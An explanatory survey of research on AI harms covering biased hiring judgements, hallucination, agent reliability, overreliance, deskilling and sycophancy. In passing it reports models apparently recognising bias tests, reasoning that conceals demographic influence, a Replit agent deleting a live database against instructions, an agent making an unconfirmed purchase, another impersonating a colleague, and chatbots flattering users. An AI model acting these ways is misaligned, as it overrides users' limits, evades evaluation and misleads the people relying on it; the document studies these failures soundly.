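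*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. Across 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups, no difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The gap in job shortlisting was about 0.2 percentage points. Being listed first raised an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any effect of race the study measured.

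A possible explanation is that the models recognized the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them an undisguised ranking task and asked what it was for, they identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked all otherwise identical applicants as equal, even those who differed only in a hobby, so undisguised rankings can't reveal any preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by mixing applicants of different quality. Without being asked about its purpose, the models then identified it as a fairness test only 2% of the time, and they still showed no detectable bias. This is good evidence that any penalty for names is small in these models, though the study used only 12 basic profiles for each field.

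### Prompts that change the result

A model that looks fair in a simple test can become biased when the prompt is more realistic. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told several models to screen résumés and not to discriminate. With a short prompt, this instruction kept racial and gender gaps in interview rates close to zero. When they added details that an employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men.

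Karvonen and Marks suspected that the praise for diversity on Meta's careers page had caused the bias, but the bias remained when they deleted that praise. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the bias in one setting, but the top-10% rule brought it back. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's group changed, so an employer reading it would have seen no sign of bias.

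The direction of bias can also depend on what the model has to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the researchers had also added stereotyped wording to the résumés, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When they kept the wording the same, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. So some of the gap is due to gender itself, but much of it is due to the stereotyped wording.

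The results of a bias test can depend on how the test is designed. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different ways of signalling the same demographic group produce different results. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten testing tools to ten leading models. The tools detected bias, but their rankings of the models didn't reliably match.

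Later models favour the groups that human employers tend to reject, which cannot be explained by models simply learning society's prejudices from text and repeating them. That explanation fits GPT-3.5 quite well. Gao and colleagues and Törnberg both suggest that developers trained their models to avoid the most familiar kind of discrimination and overcorrected. This is plausible, but neither study tested it by comparing models before and after such training.

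Reversed bias is also unfair, since a model that rejects a White man because of his name denies him a fair chance at the job. An average gap near zero can also hide unfairness. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found little average discrimination against minority groups, but the same signs of skill counted more for some groups than for others. In an audit of about 361,000 résumés, cited by Keita and colleagues, a GPT model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. An average over all Black applicants would obscure the lower scores for Black men.

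Removing names from résumés is often not enough to prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks found that models also favoured candidates whose résumés mentioned historically Black colleges. *Beyond the Name* (2026) notes that subtle cultural markers can reveal an applicant's ethnicity even in an anonymised résumé. Karvonen and Marks had more success when they located the patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to race and gender and set them to a neutral midpoint. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. General ability barely changed in two of the four models, but another scored 3.7 points lower on a standard knowledge test. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer who rents a closed model doesn't have.

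### Prejudice that name tests miss

Language models can show racial bias in response to a person's dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models pairs of texts in African American English and standard English, without mentioning race in the prompts. In one pair, the texts began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical murder trials they chose the death penalty for them more often.

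When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models produced only positive stereotypes, but their strongest associations with African American English were all negative. Both models were trained with human feedback, which Hofmann and colleagues conclude hid the prejudice without removing it. They also tested Appalachian English and texts with errors to see whether the models responded negatively to any non-standard text, and found that this could not fully account for the results.

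In a 2026 study, Törnberg found prejudice against African American English in all 19 models tested, including GPT-5. On average, the models were about 30 percentage points less likely to call a person hireable when the same text was in African American English, although they rated applicants with Black names about three points more hireable than those with White names. They were also 77 points less likely to call the text professional, but this is weaker evidence of prejudice because many people take "professional" to mean standard English. Sixteen of the models were also less likely to call the writer intelligent, which is harder to excuse. The experiment used only 35 pairs of texts, with dialect features added by rule, so the gaps could be smaller or larger in real applications.

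Language models seem to show more dialect bias when they compare texts side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three older models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gaps between dialects grew when a model saw both versions together, as it would when ranking candidates, and for two of the models they grew further when the prompt named the dialects. This appears to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models gave positive answers when race was mentioned openly, but naming a dialect is not quite the same as naming a race. Kondapally and colleagues then trained one model to give both versions equal scores, which helped with some traits but widened the gap on others.

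A different test, which Bai and colleagues adapted from psychology in 2025, has the model match a list of pleasant and unpleasant words to two groups. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used it on models that showed no bias when asked directly, and most of them paired the unpleasant words with "transgender" and the pleasant ones with "cisgender". *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such bias shrinks when models reason before they answer. It also found significant associations in a version of the test that involved no social groups. The test therefore partly measures which words tend to occur together, and a bad score doesn't mean a model would reject a transgender applicant. Still, according to Keita and colleagues, the models that Bai's team tested also showed stereotypes when they had to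 choose between two candidates.

### Comparison with human decisions

Defenders of hiring models often point out that recruiters are biased too. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination that had changed little over time. The newest models probably discriminate less by name than the average US employer, but they compare less favourably on dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found that the models' hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had recorded among Americans since 1933, although people may conceal their prejudices in a survey, and the comparison covers stereotypes rather than decisions. Even a small bias could also shut the same people out of many jobs if employers share a model, a concern that *Monocultural Biases* (2026) examines.

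Most of these experiments use prompts that researchers wrote. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) instead studies a system in daily use at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of CVs, with names and photos hidden, and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender has first offered them a list of candidates, which they can ignore. Kaya and Bogers compared the results for 58,765 vacancies by dividing women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means equal chances.

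| Who selected the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The recommender alone (its top candidates) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who ignored the recommender | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the recommender and then searched | 0.854 |

By this measure, the recommender was more biased than the recruiters, and the two together were the fairest. But recruiters decided when to look at the list, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others. The measure also compares candidates with everyone in the database, not only those who were qualified. If Jobindex had many vacancies in mostly male trades, the ratio would fall below 1 without any unfairness. The mix of vacancies can't be the whole explanation, though, because women were also under-represented within 85% of job categories.

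People do not always correct a biased system. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a hiring study cited by Kaya and Bogers, found that biased recommendations from language models changed people's decisions. The Danish figures suggest that whether people correct the bias may depend partly on whether they look beyond the system's recommendations. When recruiters only picked from the recommender's list, the ratio was 0.791, lower than without the recommender. Among the candidates they then found through their own searches, it was 0.876.

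## Wrong answers and inconsistent behaviour

The most common worry among Pew's experts is that AI systems give people inaccurate information. The best models now get nearly all easy questions right, but it's hard to predict which ones they will get wrong, and a wrong answer usually sounds as confident as a right one.

### Accuracy and reliability

Suppose two AI agents each handle 100 refund requests for an airline, and each gets 60 right. Agent A always fails on the 40 requests that involve foreign currencies and always succeeds on the rest. Agent B has a 60% chance of getting any request right, so it might refuse a claim today and pay the same claim tomorrow. Both agents are 60% accurate, but the airline can send foreign-currency requests to its staff and leave the rest to agent A. It can't divide the work this way with agent B because it can't predict which requests agent B will get wrong.

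Agent A is the more reliable of the two. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency: whether repeated runs of the same task turn out the same way;
- robustness: whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, broken tools and changed data formats;
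- predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it will fail;
- safety: how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm this does.

If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, then

consistency = (2p − 1)²,

averaged over all tasks. Agent A scores 1, because p is either 0 or 1 for every request. Agent B scores 0.04. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy.

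For systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability, roughly whether the system can recover from a failure and whether people can keep it under control.

### Why language models hallucinate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

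They argue that such hallucinations start in pre-training and would arise even if every sentence in the training data were true. Pre-training teaches a model which sentences are likely. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but no pattern lets them work out a birthday that the data doesn't mention. A model has still learned that a sentence about a birthday contains a date, so it produces one, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

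To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare producing a statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is true. They prove that, roughly,

share of false statements produced ≥ 2 × share of wrong true-or-false judgements.

A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday illustrates the factor of 2. If it guesses, it will get about half of the true-or-false questions wrong, but it will nearly always be wrong when it has to name the date. The full theorem subtracts two corrections. One is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities match the data, which pre-training encourages.

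For facts that follow no pattern, the theory gives a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This result builds on Alan Turing's method of using the items that appear once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others.

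Models also hallucinate when they repeat mistakes in the training data or are poorly suited to a task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models receive words in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out first and got it right.

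None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise responded "I don't know", would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use as a chatbot. The theorem applies to models before post-training, which can teach them to respond "I don't know" when they lack the answer.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training has reduced hallucinations but not eliminated them, and Kalai and colleagues largely blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that says it doesn't know, and usually better. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident,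 fluent answers, so training on their ratings also encourages bluffing.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state how sure a model must be before it answers, and that wrong answers should cost points. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would then score on average

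0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6,

so it does better to say "I don't know". At 90% confidence the average is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so it should answer. At exactly 75% it makes no difference.

Some school exams, including India's engineering entrance exam, already penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the same penalties in mainstream AI tests, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when developers compete on the others.

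The statistical argument is convincing. The claim about tests is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under the new scoring to see whether it hallucinated less. Their remedy also depends on a model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, and the evidence on that is mixed. After pre-training, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

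In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed doubt in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Doubt was therefore a sign of error, but a weak one, and 40.2% of the answers that expressed no doubt were wrong. When a question left out something the models needed to know, such as which person it was about, only 27 of 471 attempts to answer pointed out the gap or stated an assumption.

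### False answers in courts, research, news and health

Language models easily invent citations, because the strict format is easy to learn but the names, dates and page numbers follow hardly any pattern. In 2023 a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and filed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered that it was. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected hundreds of cases from around the world in which people submitted AI-invented material to courts.

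Invented citations also appear in AI research papers. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 of them in papers accepted by NeurIPS, an AI conference. They came from roughly 50 of more than 4,800 papers, or about 1%. An invented citation means that nobody, including the reviewers, looked up the source, but it doesn't mean that the paper's results are wrong.

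For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources, and major inaccuracies in 20%. The figures may not describe today's assistants, because the versions tested are now well over a year old. Broadcasters also compete with these assistants for audiences.

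In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) built a test from more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews, in which experts weigh all the studies on a medical question. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on how many of its facts the review supported and how many of the review's conclusions it included. The best of eight models and research agents scored 0.337 without access to the review. Consumer tools, including OpenEvidence, which many US doctors use, and Google's AI Overview, scored between 0.361 and 0.522, although they could have looked the review up.

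An answer loses points for omissions and for true statements that the review doesn't mention, as well as for errors, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the answer is false. The scoring is also uncertain, since two doctors who checked whether the reviews supported particular facts agreed only 69% of the time. Still, Jung and colleagues found that some of the consumer tools' answers contradicted the reviews, which is more serious than an omission when a patient may act on the answer.

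### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In most tests, a model answers each question once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google study, tested whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. One question has a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, and the questions in each family test the same skill with different details. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times and estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times.

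The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right in 86% of families. The table shows five of the 18 models, including some weaker ones.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
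| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Much of the drop comes from requiring many correct answers in a row. A model that failed 3% of the time at random would get 16 right answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The best models did better than this because their errors cluster on particular questions, but these errors are hard to predict. In most of the families where a leading model made an error, it answered three of the four questions correctly every time, so success on three similar questions doesn't guarantee success on the fourth.

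About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting keys that overlap on a ring. Reasoning for longer raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for full consistency from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Another 8% of the wrong answers came from answering a familiar version of the question and missing a changed detail, such as a new condition in a well-known riddle.

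These rates probably overstate everyday errors, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The rates also aren't evidence that people are more reliable. Human raters, working without calculators, got 90.8% right, a lower score than the best models. They answered each question only once, so their consistency wasn't measured.

But the tasks that are hard for people can differ from those that are hard for models. The raters did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for the raters but hard for the models. Someone who judges a model as they would a new colleague may therefore check its logic but not its counting.

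### How errors compound in agents

An agent may need hundreds of steps to finish a task, and one bad step can ruin the whole task. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs an error, its chance of completing N steps is pᴺ. With 99% success per step, its chance of completing 100 steps is about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
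|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. By the formula above, an agent with 99% success per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has the same chance of completing about 690, though the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

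Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts, because their errors aren't independent and they can repair some of them. To study how errors depend on earlier ones, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. They counted a step as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. When they planted wrong totals in the record of the model's earlier answers, the model made more new mistakes. They attribute this to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so errors in the record make further errors more likely. Reasoning models did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

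An agent that can repair its errors is much more likely to finish a long task with none outstanding. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, illustrate this with an imaginary agent that has a 3% chance of making an error at each step. While an error stands, each further step has a 5% chance of making it irreversible. The agent's chance of ending 100 steps with no outstanding errors is about 5% if it never repairs them, and about 60% if it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step.

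Agents do not always repair their errors. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Researchers also analyzed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The first error typically came about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in most of those no agent acted on it. An AI model labelled the runs, and a sample of only failures can't show how often agents recover. Still, the results suggest that many failures are preventable, since the agents often had the information they needed.

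### Two years of agent tests

Some failures have caused damage in real use. Rabanser and colleagues list an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to find out whether agents were becoming more reliable. The agents did 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 customer-service tasks. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and deliberately broke some of the tools. Accuracy rose substantially over the period. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. The agents handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when the same request was worded differently.

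Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence matched their success rates more closely. On the general tasks, however, their confidence was no better at distinguishing successes from failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. The newest models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

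The consistency measure may make progress look slower than it is. An agent that improves from 10% to 50% success on a task falls from 0.64 to 0 on consistency, though most users would prefer the improved agent. The overall score also rewards agents for taking similar steps and costing a similar amount each time, which matters more to an auditor than to a customer. The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is credible, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on how one measures it.

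### What counts as reliable enough

How reliable a system needs to be depends on how much harm an error does, whether anyone can undo it and whether a person checks the work. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), the payments company Stripe accepts more than 1,300 agent-written code changes each week after human review. Such an agent can fail fairly often and still save time if reviewers catch its errors, though they sometimes miss them. An agent that pays out refunds on its own needs to be much more reliable. Each company currently sets its own limits for its agents, so an agent that one bank considers reliable might not be acceptable at another.

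Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in *New Paper*, a summary of the Princeton study, that agents working alone where the stakes are high need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. That allows between one error in 1,000 tasks and one in 100,000. This is a sensible rough guide, but people in many jobs don't meet that standard, and a system that falls well short of it can still reduce harm if it makes fewer serious errors than the person it replaces.

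Waymo found that its driverless cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Yet California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

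The 82% figure is the company's own, but the ban can be reasonable even if the figure is exactly right. An average over millions of mostly ordinary miles is weak evidence of how the cars behave at a closed freeway, where a rare mistake could kill road workers. Cars that run the same software are also likely to repeat the same mistake, as several did here. On city streets, however, taking the cars off the road would probably lead to more injuries if the figure is even roughly right. Banning them from freeways but not from city streets is consistent with both points.

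Many people expect better models to solve the problem, and recent progress gives them good reason. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the share of question families in *Humanity's First Exam* with all 16 answers right rose from 50% to 74%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but say agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks. They calculate that if the trend in their data continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They don't expect the trend to continue that way, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

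The optimists are probably right about any fixed task, and AI systems may soon make hardly any errors on today's easy questions. But people give better agents longer tasks, which require a lower error rate at each step. Low error rates are also hard to confirm. To be 95% sure that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, a tester would need to see it succeed at about 300,000 in a row. Waymo has enough driving data for tests on that scale, but a hospital or small company that wants to use an agent usually lacks comparable data.

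## Overreliance and harm to people who trust AI systems

Overreliance, or trusting an AI system more than its performance warrants, is a separate problem from model error. Suppose an accountant uses an AI system that gets 98 of every 100 tax returns right. She catches the two bad returns if she checks its work, but if she has stopped checking, two clients pay a penalty even though the system's error rate is the same.

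Researchers often measure overreliance by counting how often people accept wrong answers, and Shen and Tamkin (2026) define the term that way in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. This measure can be misleading because accepting a wrong answer is reasonable if the system is right 999 times in 1,000 and checking takes an hour. It also leaves out the harm that can occur when every answer is right, as when people lose a skill they still need or come to depend on a chatbot emotionally.

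There is good evidence that chatbots can weaken people's learning and judgement in the short term. The evidence of lasting damage is thinner, and nobody knows how many mental-health crises chatbots have caused.

### Medical advice

A model that can answer a question correctly may still be of little use to the person asking. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had helped write. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling a doctor or going to urgent care. Some used one of three language models, including GPT-4o, while a control group used other methods, such as an internet search.

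*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right action about 56% of the time, compared with about 44% for people using them, according to the Science News article *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. People with a chatbot chose the right action no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying the condition.

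In *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, later revised), Du, Paluch and colleagues attribute the failure in the trial to people leaving out information the model needed and having trouble using its suggestions. Doctors deal with missing information by asking questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history alone matched the final one in 66 cases.

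Only some of these failures are overreliance, such as when a participant described half the symptoms and then believed the model's reply. The headline figures also include participants who relied on the model too little and ignored a correct suggestion. The participants were imagining an illness, and people who are really ill may take more care, or may panic.

The models in the trial are now old. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six newer ones, without human users, on judging how urgently 60 written cases needed care. They were right about 80% of the time, but every model did worse when the case listed only symptoms and no objective data, as a report from someone at home usually would. GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, fell from 82.5% to 65.8%.

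A chatbot that asks better questions might close much of the gap. Du and colleagues describe a trial of AMIE, a system built for diagnostic conversations, which performed strongly in 159 scenarios alongside 20 primary care doctors. But the patients were trained actors using text chat, who probably describe their symptoms more clearly than most patients do.

Medical training doesn't guarantee good use of a model either. In a trial with 50 physicians that Du and colleagues also cite, access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well alone. When Du and colleagues had a doctor watch a patient ask GPT-4 about neck pain, the patient found its suggestion of ibuprofen plausible, but the doctor objected to it. The doctor said that checking the answers took more effort than making a diagnosis without them.

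### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks anything suspicious on the screen. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it routinely. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations from the three months before, and in 22.4% of the 648 from the three months after.

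*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats this as an early signal. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But nobody randomised the examinations, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had the AI software, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

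| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors using the software was statistically significant.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when the software is on, a habit that could well be reversible. But the Norwegian trial may also have missed a real decline. It didn't count polyps under 5 mm, and its results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise.

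People who rely on AI while learning a skill may never acquire it. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They randomly gave half of them an assistant based on GPT-4o, allowed everyone up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then quizzed them without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the marks (17% according to the paper), or roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. It also wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant.

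The largest gap was on debugging questions. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them more. Within the AI group, scores varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
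| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been stronger programmers. The overall difference is more trustworthy because assignment was random, but it comes from one short session with a quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show how a year of working with AI affects a programmer. Abstaining from AI also proved hard, as between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use it in the first two pilot studies did so anyway.

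Losing a skill isn't always harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but has GPS. But programmers need debugging skills to notice when the AI's code is wrong, and those who never learn them have little choice but to trust the code.

Nobody has shown that such losses are widespread. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only in small groups, while AI companies' usage data covers millions of people but doesn't measure what they have learned.

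### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, even when the user is wrong. Training on human approval can produce it unintentionally. People like to hear that they are right, so raters choose agreeable answers somewhat more often than those answers deserve. A reward model trained on these choices learns to favour agreement, and so does the main model trained on its scores. If a developer also trains on users' thumbs-up ratings, they introduce the same bias again.

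Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on questions about personal dilemmas in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. One user had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The reply began, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire", according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

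One set of questions came from people who had asked a Reddit forum whether they behaved badly and were told they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases, according to a 2025 preprint of the paper. Much of the human advice used for comparison came from strangers on Reddit and advice columnists, who are probably blunter than friends. The 49% figure therefore doesn't show that chatbots flatter people more than their friends do.

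The team then tested the effect on users. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a single reply to it. The effects were larger there, at about 2 and 1.5 points. The published version added a further experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

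Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use that chatbot again. They judged both versions equally objective, so they seem not to have noticed the flattery.

These experiments are well designed, but they measured what people said they would do straight after a chat, not whether they apologised. They also compared the flattering chatbot with one that didn't take the user's side, so some of the difference may come from the second chatbot talking people out of their view rather than from flattery making them more stubborn.

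### How often conversations weaken people's judgement

Sharma and colleagues, two of them at Anthropic, looked for such effects in real use. They used AI models to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for three ways a conversation could weaken a user's judgement: encouraging false beliefs, making moral judgements for the user, and taking over decisions that should reflect the user's own values.

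Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In other conversations, it wrote users' romantic messages in full and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users sent such messages and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

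The risk varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs if the same rate applied.

Most of these figures describe a risk of harm, because transcripts seldom show what a person did next. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to report a regret. The study covers one company's product and doesn't compare it with the advice people get from friends, horoscopes or internet forums.

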